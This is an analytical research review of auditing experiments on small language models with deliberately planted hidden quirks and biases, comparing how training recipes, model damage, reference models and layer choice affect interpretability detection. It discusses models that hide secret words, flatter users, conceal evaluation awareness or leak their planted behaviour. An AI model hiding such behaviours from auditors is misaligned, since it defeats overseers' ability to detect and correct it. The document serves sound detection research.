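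With TD and SDF, Gemma also needed much less training than OLMo to acquire the quirks. For submarines, post-hoc TD on quirk data alone took 240 examples on Gemma and 1,040 on OLMo. For Italian food, SDF on Gemma took only 80 documents, or five updates of 16 each. The same recipe can therefore involve different amounts of training on each model, which may be one reason the rankings change.

### What else differs between the runs

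The researchers matched the expression rate across variants by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data, so the variants differ in both of these as well as in the training objective. Integrated and post-hoc runs also start from different checkpoints. The experiment therefore compares whole training procedures, and we can't attribute a difference between variants to any one factor without further evidence.

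The published settings provide some of that evidence. The table compares integrated DPO with post-hoc DPO on quirk data alone, where the first version of the paper gives settings. The quirk-pair counts for the integrated runs are estimates based on their shares of quirk data.

| Model and quirk | Learning rate, integrated | Learning rate, post-hoc | Quirk pairs seen, integrated | Quirk pairs seen, post-hoc |
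|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, cake | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 9,000 | 2,688 |
| OLMo, Italian food | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | about 4,500 | 2,560 |
| OLMo, submarines | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 7,000 | 368 |
| Gemma, Italian food | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | about 4,500 | 2,816 |
| Gemma, submarines | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | about 7,000 | 304 |

The integrated organisms were trained on more quirk pairs in every case, and on about twenty times as many for the submarine quirk. So less exposure to the quirk can't be why they are harder to interpret.

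Learning rate is a more plausible explanation on OLMo, where it was four times higher in two of the three post-hoc runs. Larger steps might change the model more crudely and leave a clearer trace. But on Gemma the post-hoc runs had the lower rate, and the integrated organisms still scored lowest or close to lowest with oracles and steering. A higher learning rate therefore can't fully explain why integrated DPO is harder to read than post-hoc DPO. It could still contribute to the gap between integrated DPO and supervised fine-tuning, because the TD and SDF runs had higher rates than the integrated runs on both models.

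The Italian food runs on OLMo come closest to a controlled comparison. Integrated and post-hoc DPO used the same learning rate and batch size (128 pairs). The remaining differences are the starting checkpoint, the other 98.8% of the data, and the number of updates (about 2,960 against 20). The integrated organism was easier to read with the logit lens at both layer 7 and layer 14.

The post-hoc DPO run for Italian food that included unrelated data used ten times that learning rate. At layer 14 it scored 0.019, compared with 0.001 for the run without unrelated data. This is what we would expect if a high learning rate makes a quirk more visible to the lens, but it is weak evidence because the two runs also differ in their data and batch size.

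The starting checkpoint is harder to assess, because it never varies independently of the rest. A useful control would repeat the integrated run with all the quirk pairs moved to the end of the stage and everything else unchanged. If that organism were as easy to read as a post-hoc one, concentrated training would be the cause. If it were still hard to read, the researchers would have to look at the checkpoint or the learning rate.

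### Equal expression rates and equal behaviour

Organisms can reach the same expression rate in different ways. One cake organism might always repeat two or three of the eight false facts and never the others, while another might repeat each of the eight about 30% of the time. If the test prompts cover the facts evenly, both have a rate of about 30%, but the first may encode its few facts much more strongly. A single remark from a submarine organism also counts as much as three paragraphs.

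Szablewski and colleagues note that small differences also remain outside the trigger context. In their first set of measurements, the submarine organism trained with TD showed the reaction most often on general prompts, at 1.2% compared with 0.3% for the integrated organism, and it was also the easiest to read with the logit lens. But behaviour on general prompts doesn't explain the whole pattern. The post-hoc DPO organism showed the reaction on only 0.1% of general prompts, less than any other variant, yet its logit-lens score was six times that of the integrated organism.

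The experiment also can't show how much a quirk's strength matters, since strength varies only between quirks. The submarine organisms have the highest expression rate and the highest logit-lens scores, but submarines might be easy to detect for another reason, such as having a distinctive vocabulary. The researchers suggest training each quirk at several matched levels of strength to find out.

### Small models and harmless quirks

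A model with one billion parameters is probably too small for behaviours like deception, which require it to keep track of what others know. Szablewski and colleagues list their small models and harmless quirks as limitations, and call testing larger models and safety-relevant behaviours an important next step. Results for a harmless quirk, such as a fondness for submarines, don't show whether integrated training would also make deception harder to detect. Deception may involve several concepts at once, which could give a white-box method more to find or make the signal from each concept weaker.

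The small models and mild quirks also make low scores harder to interpret. In the abstract of the first version, which had 54 organisms and appears in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Szablewski and colleagues concluded that current interpretability methods are less capable than earlier work suggested. But when a method misses a preference for Italian food, the cause may be a weak method or a weak preference. An organism that shows its quirk in 12% of food conversations may have little trace of it in its activations.

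This objection applies less to the differences between equally strong variants, because all variants of a quirk have the same base model and roughly the same expression rate. The training method also seems to matter in larger models. In AuditBench, whose organisms have 70 billion parameters, an agent's success depended heavily on it, though partly because some organisms confessed more readily than others. The submarine organisms show that large differences can remain when the behaviour is nearly the same, at least for the logit lens on a small model.

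## Whether training damages the model, and which way that biases the test

Matching organisms on how often they show a quirk doesn't rule out damage to their other behavior. Wang and colleagues describe two cake organisms that give false baking advice at the same rate, but one answers ordinary questions normally while the other keeps repeating itself.

Damage could bias a test in either direction. A damaged organism might repeat its training data in unrelated conversations, which would make the audit too easy, or its activations might become so disordered that a method fails for reasons unrelated to the quirk. Either way, the scores would be poor evidence about released models, because developers rarely release a model that can't hold a conversation.

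### Signs of damage in public organisms

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, reports tests of three public collections of model organisms: AuditBench, a set of models with emergent misalignment, and a set of models trained to play characters, such as a poetic or a loving one. The researchers compared how well each organism and its original model answered general-knowledge questions (the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU), followed precise instructions, and predicted a million tokens of web text, and how often each refused harmless requests. They also scored the coherence of each model's preferences from 0 to 1, because they expect most useful agents and most dangerous ones to have coherent preferences.

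Nearly every organism had less coherent preferences than its original model. Most kept their general knowledge but followed instructions less reliably and predicted web text less accurately. None stayed close to its original model on every test.

Some organisms also had trouble with reasoning. Qwen3 14B can write out its thinking before it responds, but in the AuditBench version that defers to users, the share of responses with properly formed thinking fell from 100% to 56%. The model wrote junk in place of its thinking, such as the Chinese word for "law enforcement", or left out the markers around its thinking. When forced to think first, it still seemed able to use its thinking well.

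The most serious finding for audits is that some models leak their training data. Some AuditBench models learned their behaviour from documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI system from a fictional laboratory called Nexus. When the researchers asked the flattery model what had inspired the author of a book, its answer was PRISM-4's communication patterns. Of 18,584 completions from the Qwen 14B organisms trained on synthetic documents, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if it were documented fact.

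By these figures, about 3% of completions (0.152 × 0.41 × 0.5) revealed the behaviour unprompted. If these leaks occurred evenly across models and prompts, an auditor who read 100 completions would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one. A white-box method that finds the behaviour in such a model may add nothing to what the auditor could learn by reading its output.

The researchers who ranked completions by their difference in perplexity had also found leaks outside AuditBench. In a comment on the post, they reported that an auditor given the top-ranked completions detected AuditBench's behaviours 73% of the time on average, more than with any other tool evaluated so far. They expect future deceptive models not to leak like this, so success on these organisms could be a misleading sign of how well a tool works.

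### How serious the damage is

One of AuditBench's creators replied that the Qwen models' reasoning broke because the team had deliberately trained them without reasoning, in a chat format that left out the thinking markers. They did this because it is harder to stop a model from revealing its secrets when it writes out its reasoning. They used Llama models for all of their core results. Another commenter had seen the same kind of training ruin a larger Qwen model's ability to reason, so the damage is real, but it comes from a particular mismatch in format. The count of leaks also comes from Qwen models, so it doesn't show how often the Llama models leak.

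A third commenter thought most of the other evidence was weak. Perplexity on web text is a poor measure for a chat model, which may get worse at predicting web pages without getting worse as an assistant. Some of the lower scores also reflect what the training was meant to do, since a model that has learned to be poetic or to flatter will follow precise instructions less closely. The commenter was surprised, though, that instruction-following dropped in a model trained to be good, and thought the loss of coherent preferences might be real. On this view, the organisms' quirks affecting too much of their behavior is a bigger concern than general damage. That is a problem for hard auditing tests but not for research on emergent misalignment.

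Arcadia Alignment didn't run any white-box methods on these organisms. The leaks give a clear reason to expect audits of them to be too easy. The other results show that training changed the models, but they don't show how those changes affect an audit.

### Severity and two kinds of realism

Whether damage matters depends on what the model organism is for. Arcadia Alignment distinguishes three properties of organisms. Severity is how strongly and reliably the organism shows the behaviour in the contexts where it should appear. Training realism is whether the behaviour could emerge and persist in a plausible development process. Realism of behaviour is whether the organism still acts like a model that a developer might deploy.

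A researcher testing a mitigation, such as further training to remove a behaviour, may want a model organism that shows the behaviour severely, because a mitigation that works on a near-worst case will probably work on milder ones. A researcher studying how a behaviour arises needs an organism that was trained realistically, and one studying how it shows up in practice also needs the organism to behave realistically.

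Tests of detection don't quite match either use. A more severe quirk is probably easier to detect, even though it makes a test of a mitigation more demanding. So a conservative test of a white-box method would need a mild or well-hidden quirk, in a model that is realistic in both senses.

Some damage may be harmless for one purpose but not for another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built for research on models that recognise a test without mentioning it. The model scores slightly lower on benchmarks than the original and writes much shorter responses. The researchers don't count this as substantial degradation, partly because short responses don't hinder their study. Short responses could matter more in a test of steering, because the investigator would have less text to read.

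### Measuring more than the quirk

Wang and colleagues developed a set of measurements for how realistically a model organism behaves. They want an organism to show the planted behaviour, keep its general capabilities, and produce natural outputs and activations.

| Objective | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | how often it appears with the trigger, and how often without it |
| Capabilities | accuracy on MMLU and, for specialised models, on questions from their field |
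| Capabilities | quality of chat responses, as graded by a judge on the benchmark MT-Bench |
| Naturalness | how well a judge can tell the organism's written reasoning on maths problems from the original model's |
| Naturalness | share of tokens related to the training in the activation difference on unrelated text |

They rescale the last four kinds of measurement so that 1 means indistinguishable from the original model. A judge that can only guess will identify the source of the reasoning correctly 50% of the time, so an accuracy of d becomes a score of 2(1 − d), capped at 1. For example, an accuracy of 77% becomes 0.46.

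These measurements showed damage in Szablewski and colleagues' organisms that a simpler check had missed. In that check, a language model judged whether the organisms' text was coherent. The cake organism trained on transcripts and unrelated data passed, but it scored only 3.85 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.34 for OLMo without the quirk. The integrated cake organism scored 5.59.

### Retraining 80 organisms

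To see whether less damage changes audit results, Wang and colleagues retrained organisms from Pando, a suite that Zhong and colleagues released in 2026. Each organism is a version of Gemma 2 2B that is given a description of a car and follows a hidden rule to recommend whether to buy it. Each rule is a decision tree with between one and four questions in a row. A simple rule might be to buy any car from 2010 or earlier.

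Zhong and colleagues had used supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues took 20 organisms at each tree depth and used DPO to train a counterpart for each, which had to follow the same rule at least 95% of the time. The table shows the averages for the shallowest and deepest trees.

| Version | MT-Bench, depth 1 | MT-Bench, depth 4 | Reasoning identified, depth 1 | Reasoning identified, depth 4 |
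|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 7.5 | 7.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.7 | 5.9 | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| DPO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 53.0% | 57.6% |

They then gave an agent ten of an organism's recommendations and the output of an interpretability tool, and asked it to work out the rule. A second agent applied the proposed rule to 90 other cars. The researchers did this for nine tools, including two baselines with no access to the model's internals, and repeated each trial five times.

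Rules tended to become easier to find with the logit lens in the organisms whose capabilities recovered most. Changes in the four scores explained 25% of the variation in the lens's improvement, beyond what tree depth explained. Only one other tool showed a significant relationship, and that result was not robust to leaving out single organisms. Damage may therefore make the logit lens less effective while leaving most other methods unaffected, which could change how the methods rank.

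One organism, for example, has a rule that depends mainly on the brand, and it usually rejects BMWs. After retraining, "BMW" rose from an average rank of 22.6 to 7.9 among the lens's tokens for rejected BMWs. The agent proposed a rule based on price alone in four of five runs with the old organism, but included the brand in four of five with the retrained one.

In a simpler analysis of the same suite, the original organisms with higher capability scores had rules that were easier to find with most tools, but Wang and colleagues traced this pattern to the rules themselves. Some deep trees reduce to a single question because several branches lead to the same answer. A simple rule is easier to guess, and planting it does less damage. The pattern also appeared for an agent that saw only the ten recommendations, and the organism's general capabilities can't have helped that agent. When the researchers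 controlled for the rules' simplicity, no significant correlation remained.

They argue that comparing two versions of the same organism avoids the problem, because both follow the same rule. The comparison removes any fixed effect of the rule, but the rule's complexity could still affect how much both quantities change. For example, agents solve the simplest rules perfectly before and after retraining, so those organisms have no room to improve.

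### Merging an organism with its original model

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to repair damage after training, by averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) W_base + q W_target

W_base stands for the original model's weights and W_target for the organism's. If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, merging with q = 0.8 gives 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.58, which keeps 80% of the change. Setting q to 1 leaves the organism unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the quirk.

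The method is useful because the quirk and the damage fade at different rates. In one organism, the planted behaviour appeared a little over 70% of the time at both q = 1 and q = 0.8, and fell below the researchers' threshold only at q = 0.6. As q fell, accuracy on medical questions rose from 82% of the original model's level towards 97%.

Merging may do less to make the quirk harder to read, because it shrinks every weight change by the same factor. If the activations change roughly in proportion, the average difference δ̄ gets shorter but points in the same direction. Methods that discard its length, such as the logit lens and activation oracles, should then give nearly the same output. A merged organism could therefore behave very naturally and still have a quirk that is unnaturally easy to read.

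### Auditing clinical biases

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. They trained 603 candidate models, including merged versions, and kept the 163 that showed the intended bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it.

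The table gives the average of five scores for capabilities and naturalness, where 1 means indistinguishable from the original model.

| Bias | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DPO, then merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.921 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| Race | 0.952 | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| Gender | 0.937 | 0.980 | 0.983 |

Most of DPO's advantage came from accuracy on medical questions. The researchers suspected that DPO does less damage because it keeps the model close to its starting point, but adding an explicit penalty for drifting away didn't make supervised fine-tuning less damaging. Learning rates, which were about ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning, may explain part of the gap.

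Their DPO also included a term that directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response, as supervised fine-tuning does. Without this term, 43% of the age organisms' responses contained no usable answer, so DPO can evidently do serious damage too. Mixing in chat data made the organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the organisms picked up the formatting of that data. Other researchers recommend this mixing to hide traces of narrow training.

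An agent then audited all 163 organisms. The agent saw ten responses from each organism and could question it for up to 15 turns, in some conditions with a white-box tool. A judge graded the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The race bias was easiest to find and the age bias hardest, largely because the organisms revealed some biases in their written reasoning more often than others. When they chose the biased answer, they openly relied on the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44%, and age 9%.

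The white-box tools helped with the race bias, which was already the easiest, but steering towards honesty lowered the average grade for the age bias by 0.21. In one case, a steered response invented a prescription for lithium. The agent concluded that the model was biased towards lithium for bipolar disorder and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

The relationship between damage and detection depended on the bias. The researchers measured how often the organisms' reasoning relied on the bias and how many of the Jacobian lens's tokens related to it, then correlated both with the five scores. Eight of the 30 correlations were significant after correction. The five for race were positive, meaning that less damaged organisms revealed more, while the three for gender and age were negative. With the agent's grades as the outcome, only one of 60 correlations was significant. Wang and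 colleagues conclude that the scores predict how much a tool will reveal, but in a direction that changes with the bias, so an evaluator can't use them to tell whether a damaged organism makes a new test too easy or too hard.

### Why natural organisms can be both easier and harder to read

When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo organisms, they found that the logit lens worked better on those closest to the original model. The rank correlation between the logit lens score and MMLU was +0.76. One would expect organisms that closely resemble the original model to be harder to audit. Integrated DPO organisms do fit that expectation, since they are often among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering.

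This result holds for only one of the four set-ups they tried.

| Method | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, organism's activations alone | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Logit lens, difference from a reference model | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Activation oracle, organism's activations alone | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Activation oracle, difference from a reference model | −0.08 | −0.09 |

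Only the two correlations in the first row are significant. The evidence that integrated organisms are hard to read comes mostly from activation differences, so the two findings concern different measurements. The submarine organisms show how far these measurements can diverge. The table gives Szablewski and colleagues' logit-lens scores at the best layer for each setup.

| Submarine organism | Difference from a reference model (layer 15) | Organism's activations alone (layer 7) |
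|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.034 | 0.00081 |
| Post-hoc DPO, with unrelated data | 0.095 | 0.00051 |
| Post-hoc DPO, quirk data alone | 0.208 | 0.00054 |
| Post-hoc TD, with unrelated data | 0.162 | 0.00024 |
| Post-hoc TD, quirk data alone | 0.687 | 0.00024 |

The integrated organism scores lowest in one column and highest in the other. But the scores in the second column are tiny, and according to Szablewski and colleagues, none exceeds the noise floor.

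The tokens behind these scores suggest a less interesting explanation for the correlation. Wang and colleagues list "ships", "defenders" and "Buccane" (presumably the start of "buccaneer") for all five organisms. The three DPO organisms also produce "/sub", which could refer to submarines but occurs in web addresses and file names too. If OLMo produces these tokens without any quirk, an organism that stays close to OLMo will score higher simply because it has kept more of OLMo's stray tokens. Running the lens on OLMo itself would test this. The explanation doesn't work for the BMW example, where the token became prominent when the brand led to a rejection and disappeared when it didn't.

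The correlation also depends heavily on the difference between training objectives. Nine of the 19 organisms learned their quirk by DPO and ten by supervised fine-tuning. After adjusting for the quirk, a randomly chosen DPO organism outranks a randomly chosen one from the other group 90% of the time on MMLU and 96% of the time on the logit lens. Even if the two scores had nothing else in common, this split would produce a rank correlation of about

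3 × 9 × 10 / (19² − 1) × (2 × 0.90 − 1) × (2 × 0.96 − 1) = 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.92 = 0.55

(ignoring ties). This agrees with Wang and colleagues' own conclusion that the split accounts for most of the correlation. The rest could be chance or a real effect of damage. The 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.92 and is probably too narrow, because the 19 organisms share one base model, three quirks and seven recipes, so they are not independent.

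The correlation therefore shows that on this model, DPO tends to preserve capabilities better than supervised fine-tuning and also gives higher scores on one version of the logit lens. It doesn't show that preserving capabilities causes the higher scores. It also doesn't conflict with the results for integrated training, because integrated and post-hoc DPO organisms both belong to the DPO group.

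Capability scores measure how realistic an organism's behaviour is, while integrated training aims to make the training itself realistic, and an organism can have one kind of realism without the other. The submarine organism trained by post-hoc DPO on quirk data alone scores 38.4% on MMLU and 5.24 on MT-Bench, almost the same as OLMo's 38.6% and 5.34, so by these measures it is hardly damaged. Yet its training leaves a clear trace in the activation difference, where its quirk is far more visible than the integrated organism's.

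Merging could help separate the effects of damage from those of the recipe. Researchers could take one damaged organism, merge it at several values of q for which the expression rate stays the same, and apply each white-box method to every version. This would hold the quirk, data and training objective constant. If the logit lens improved as the organism's abilities recovered, damage would be the likely cause of its lower scores, and tests on damaged organisms would understate what the lens can do. If its output stayed the same, the differences between organisms would more likely come from how each recipe encodes the quirk.

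## How much depends on the reference model, the layer and the prompts

A method's score also depends on what the auditor has besides the organism. In their main experiments, Szablewski and colleagues gave the auditor a reference model without the quirk and reported the score from whichever layer worked best. In some of their sparse autoencoder experiments, the prompts were already about the trigger topic. Someone auditing a released model for unknown behaviour may have none of this help, so a method could do well on organisms and fail in practice even if the organisms were perfectly realistic.

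### With and without a reference model

Steering with the average difference needs a reference model by definition, but the other methods also work on an organism's activations alone. The table gives the best logit-lens score for each quirk across all OLMo organisms and all three layers.

| Quirk | Difference from a reference model | Organism's activations alone |
|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 0.024 | 0.000055 |
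| Italian food | 0.024 | 0.00013 |
| Submarines | 0.687 | 0.00081 |

The reference model raises the best score by a factor of 180 to 850. All three scores in the right-hand column come from layer 7, where Szablewski and colleagues found that no organism's lens score exceeded the noise floor without a reference model.

We should expect this at the last layer, where the logit lens applied to a single activation gives the model's own probabilities for the next token. Applied to an average over 10,000 ordinary conversations, it gives roughly the words the organism tends to write in them, and these organisms almost never write about submarines unless the subject is military. Their last-layer scores without a reference range from 0.0000009 to 0.000012. The organism trained by TD on quirk data alone has the highest score, and it also mentions submarines most often on general prompts (0.4% of the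 time). An auditor could learn as much by reading its responses. Subtracting the reference model's activations removes the ordinary words, and the lens then rescales whatever is left, however small.

Szablewski and colleagues also report that the pattern across training methods differs substantially depending on whether a reference model is used. For the logit lens, this difference is weak evidence because the scores without a reference are mostly noise. Among the five submarine organisms, the rank correlation between scores with and without a reference is +0.9 at the last layer and −0.9 at layer 7.

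The activation oracles give a clearer example. With a reference model, their accuracy on the Italian food quirk varies greatly between training methods, but without one it is roughly the same for all seven. A researcher without a reference model would therefore conclude that the training method hardly matters for this quirk. That could be wrong, because an oracle that does badly on every organism would score about the same on all of them even if they differed.

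Published results are harder to compare when only some methods use a reference model. The tools in AuditBench had no reference model, while Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens always had one. If the Lens identifies more planted behaviours than the AuditBench tools, part of its advantage comes from the extra model.

### Ancestors and siblings

A reference model can be related to the organism in two ways. An ancestor is a checkpoint from which the organism descends. A sibling has been through about the same amount of ordinary training as the organism but never learned the quirk, and the organism doesn't descend from it. For OLMo, the family tree looks like this:

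```
Checkpoint after SFT (the ancestor)
 |
 |-- ordinary DPO --> brief training on the quirk --> post-hoc organism
 |
 |-- DPO with quirk pairs added --> integrated organism
 |
 |-- ordinary DPO, data in another order --> the sibling
```

The Gemma tree has the same shape, with the finished Gemma model as the ancestor.

Subtracting the sibling's activations should remove most of the effects of ordinary DPO, which remain in the difference from the ancestor. Suppose that ordinary DPO moves the average activation by (3, 0) and the quirk moves it by (0, 1). The difference from the ancestor is then (3, 1). If the sibling's own DPO run moved it by (2.7, 0), the difference from the sibling is (0.3, 1). Rescaled to length 1, the two vectors are (0.95, 0.32) and (0.29, 0.96), so the quirk is a minor part of the first and dominates the second. (These figures are invented.)

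When Szablewski and colleagues replaced the ancestor with the sibling, the results for oracles and steering were often roughly similar, but the logit-lens results diverged widely. The toy example can't fully explain this difference, because oracles also rescale the vector. The lens may be more sensitive because it uses a softmax, so a token whose logit rises by 3 becomes about 20 times as likely relative to the others. An oracle's answer can mention submarines among several other topics and still give the investigator enough to guess the quirk. The oracle scoring was also coarser here than in the main results, because it used only the judge that checks whether the topic is roughly right.

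The oracle and steering results change little with the reference model, which is mildly reassuring for the main dispute. The evidence that integrated organisms are hard to read comes mostly from these two methods, and the finding would be less interesting if it depended on the choice of ancestor. The logit-lens scores in the earlier comparisons of training methods are less secure, because they might have been quite different with a sibling as the reference model.

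An auditor would also not normally have a sibling model. The researchers made theirs by repeating the post-training without the quirk data, which they could do only because they knew which data to leave out. A developer who reruns post-training on the same data in a different order will probably get a second model with the same unintended habits. Subtracting that model's activations would then remove evidence of the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

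### Choosing a layer

The table gives logit-lens scores for the difference from the ancestor at each layer that Szablewski and colleagues examined in OLMo.

| Organism | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, post-hoc TD, quirk data alone | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.687 |
| Submarines, post-hoc DPO, quirk data alone | 0.0003 | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Cake facts, post-hoc SDF, quirk data alone | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
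| Italian food, post-hoc DPO, with unrelated data | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Italian food, integrated DPO | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

In the first row, moving up one layer raises the score about 200-fold. An auditor who applied the logit lens only to the middle layer, the only layer Minder and colleagues used, would have missed the submarine quirk in all five organisms. An auditor who looked only at the last layer would have missed the integrated organism's preference for Italian food, assuming that its score at layer 7 is a real signal, which is in some doubt.

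The best layer also depends on the method. Steering worked considerably better at the middle layer than at the later ones for Italian food, but the reverse was true for submarines. Activation oracles could do well at both layers tested, 7 and 14, but their performance often differed greatly between the two, with no discernible trend.

Reporting the best layer is a reasonable way to measure what a method can do, but choosing that layer requires knowing the quirk, because a judge must first grade the output from each layer. An auditor who runs the method at every layer of an unfamiliar model gets several lists of tokens or several guesses, perhaps one about submarines, one about punctuation and one about artificial intelligence, and has to decide which to believe. A fairer test would give the investigator the output from all layers and grade a single conclusion.

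### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of prompts

Szablewski and colleagues originally included SAEs among their four main methods, although they already noted that a high noise floor left little valid signal. In the revised paper, they replaced SAEs with the Jacobian lens and moved the SAE results to an appendix.

Those results cover twelve Gemma organisms, five with the submarine quirk and seven with the preference for Italian food. On 50 prompts unrelated to either quirk, only one organism exceeded its noise floor. In that organism, which had the submarine quirk and was trained by TD with unrelated data mixed in, 6.2% of the features most promoted by training had a relevant label, against a floor of 5.7%. The highest-scoring Italian food organism, trained on synthetic documents alone, reached 7.0%, below its floor of 7.5%.

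For a list of 150 features, the gap between 0.062 and 0.057 is less than one feature. The floor is the 95th percentile of a curve fitted to control scores, so an organism with no signal at all has about a 5% chance of exceeding it. If the twelve results were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

so a single success among twelve is about what we should expect from noise.

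The researchers also tried 20 prompts about the trigger topic that didn't mention the reaction, such as military questions that left out submarines. For these prompts they counted only features related to the reaction, since features about the military would be expected. The table shows how many organisms exceeded the floor in comparisons with a reference model.

| Prompts | Score | Submarines | Italian food |
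|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | share of features | 1 of 5 | 0 of 7 |
| Unrelated | weighted by size of change | 0 of 5 | 0 of 7 |
| Trigger topic | share of features | 5 of 5 | 0 of 7 |
| Trigger topic | weighted by size of change | 5 of 5 | 1 of 7 |

One plausible reason for the contrast is the threshold in the SAE's encoder. The logit lens can pick up a tiny constant shift in the activations because it rescales the difference. But if a feature for submarines has a threshold of 5, and training raises its value on an unrelated prompt from 0.2 to 1.2, the SAE gives zero for both models and the change disappears. On a military prompt the value might rise from 4 to 9, which the SAE would show. (These figures are invented.)

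Without a reference model, however, ordinary Gemma exceeded the noise floor on the trigger-topic prompts for both quirks, even though nobody had trained it to have either. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that exceeding the floor in that setting doesn't indicate a quirk. Ordinary Gemma mentions submarines in 15% of its responses to military prompts, so features about submarines will sometimes be active without the quirk.

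The floor may also not account for the topic of the prompts. The controls for the submarine quirk are the Italian food organisms, which should respond to military prompts much as ordinary Gemma does. If the controls had used the same military prompts, Gemma should not have stood out from them. Gemma did stand out, which suggests the controls used prompts about food. Subtracting the reference model's features should remove most of the topic's effect, but any training that alters how a model discusses war could change features for ships and naval warfare. Running the Italian food organisms on the military prompts would show how much of the signal comes from the quirk.

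The negative result on unrelated prompts is also limited, because it rests on a single SAE for one layer of a model with one billion parameters. The judge read public labels from the website Neuronpedia and took the first label when a feature had several. A larger SAE, another layer or better labels might give a different result. An SAE trained on the organism's own data might too, since that kind helped agents win the auditing game with the hidden motive. These experiments therefore show only that this off-the-shelf SAE revealed almost nothing about a quirk until someone supplied the topic, not that SAEs are a poor method in general.

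### Oracles trained without a clean model

An activation oracle can depend on a clean model even when the auditor doesn't subtract anything. Researchers normally train the oracle from the original model and then use it to read organisms made from that model, which saves money because one oracle can be used on many organisms. Karvonen and colleagues considered it a handicap that their oracles had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. In a 2026 follow-up to the OLMo experiments, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues asked whether it was an advantage.

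They trained one oracle from an organism that prefers Italian food and another from an organism with the submarine quirk, using the version of each organism trained by TD on quirk data alone. They trained a third from OLMo's SFT checkpoint, which has neither quirk. Each oracle then read the activations of all the organisms in both families on generic prompts, at layers 7 and 14. It received either the organism's activations alone or their difference from the activations of the model the oracle was trained from.

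The oracle trained from the Italian food organism consistently did worse than the other two at detecting the preference for Italian food, no matter how the researchers had trained the organism under audit. The oracle trained from the submarine organism had the same difficulty with submarines. Yet each of these two oracles detected the other quirk about as well as the clean oracle did. This useful control shows that training from an organism hadn't simply produced a bad oracle.

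Some loss is unsurprising when the oracle reads activation differences, since both models have the quirk and the subtraction may cancel it. The researchers expected part of the signal to survive because the organisms had learned the quirk in different ways. The loss without subtraction is more informative because nothing has been removed from the activations.

Fornasiere and colleagues offer a simplified explanation. They treat an activation on a text x as a sum of parts, which for an organism we can write as

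h(x) = μ + s(x) + q(x)

where μ is the model's average activation, s(x) reflects the particular text, and q(x) reflects the quirk. The oracle's training questions concern the text, so the right answers depend on s(x). They never depend on μ or on q(x), and training penalises the oracle if it responds to either. An oracle trained from the Italian food organism meets q(x) throughout its training and learns to ignore it. One trained from a clean model never meets q(x), so it has no reason to ignore it and describes it when it appears.

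The explanation fits the results, but the experiment changes two things at once, because the oracle starts from the organism's weights and is also trained on the organism's activations. Only the training activations matter in this explanation. To separate the two factors, one could train one oracle from clean weights on the organism's activations, and another from the organism's weights on the clean model's activations. If the explanation is right, the first oracle should miss the quirk and the second should find it.

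The team found the same effect in the Taboo models, which hide a secret word. They trained a separate oracle from each model, and each oracle was significantly worse at recovering its own model's word than an oracle trained from ordinary Gemma 2 9B. Each also tended to do somewhat worse on the other Taboo models, possibly because they all share the behavior of hiding a word.

These tests used prompts that asked for hints or tried to make the model reveal its word. When the researchers switched to unrelated prompts, no oracle, including the one trained from the clean model, recovered any word. This isn't a general limit of oracles, because they could detect the fixation on submarines and the preference for Italian food on unrelated prompts. But success on Taboo does depend on the auditor already knowing to ask about the game.

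Fornasiere and colleagues describe their set-up as a worst case, because each oracle was trained from a model that fully expressed the behaviour. An oracle trained from a model that expressed the behaviour more weakly might retain some ability to report it. They recommend that future studies also report how well an oracle does when it is used to audit the model it was trained from.

### What an auditor of a deployed model would have

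Layers are the easiest of these to get, because anyone who can read a model's activations can try them all. Doing so produces more output to interpret, however.

An auditor who already suspects something can write prompts about the trigger. The OLMo team knew about the made-up cutoff dates before they looked for the cause, so they could have written prompts about dates and examined the features that became active. An auditor without a suspicion could try many topics, but with 500 topics and a floor that noise exceeds 5% of the time, they would expect about 25 false alarms, and a real quirk might add one more result.

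The reference model is the hardest to replace. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference to compare against when isolating a behaviour. A developer has earlier checkpoints of its own model, but a checkpoint is useful only if it predates the behaviour. Fornasiere and colleagues note that some behaviours emerge during pretraining and that others may have no distinct starting point.

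An earlier checkpoint is more likely to lack the behaviour, but its difference from the final model also contains more unrelated training. The team traced OLMo's cutoff dates to the SFT data, so the SFT checkpoint would come too late to serve as the reference because it has already been trained on that data. The pretrained model would work, but the difference would include everything else that post-training taught. Minder and colleagues' agent worked with a pretrained reference on narrow organisms, but their trace is unusually strong, and a behaviour with a weaker trace might be missed.

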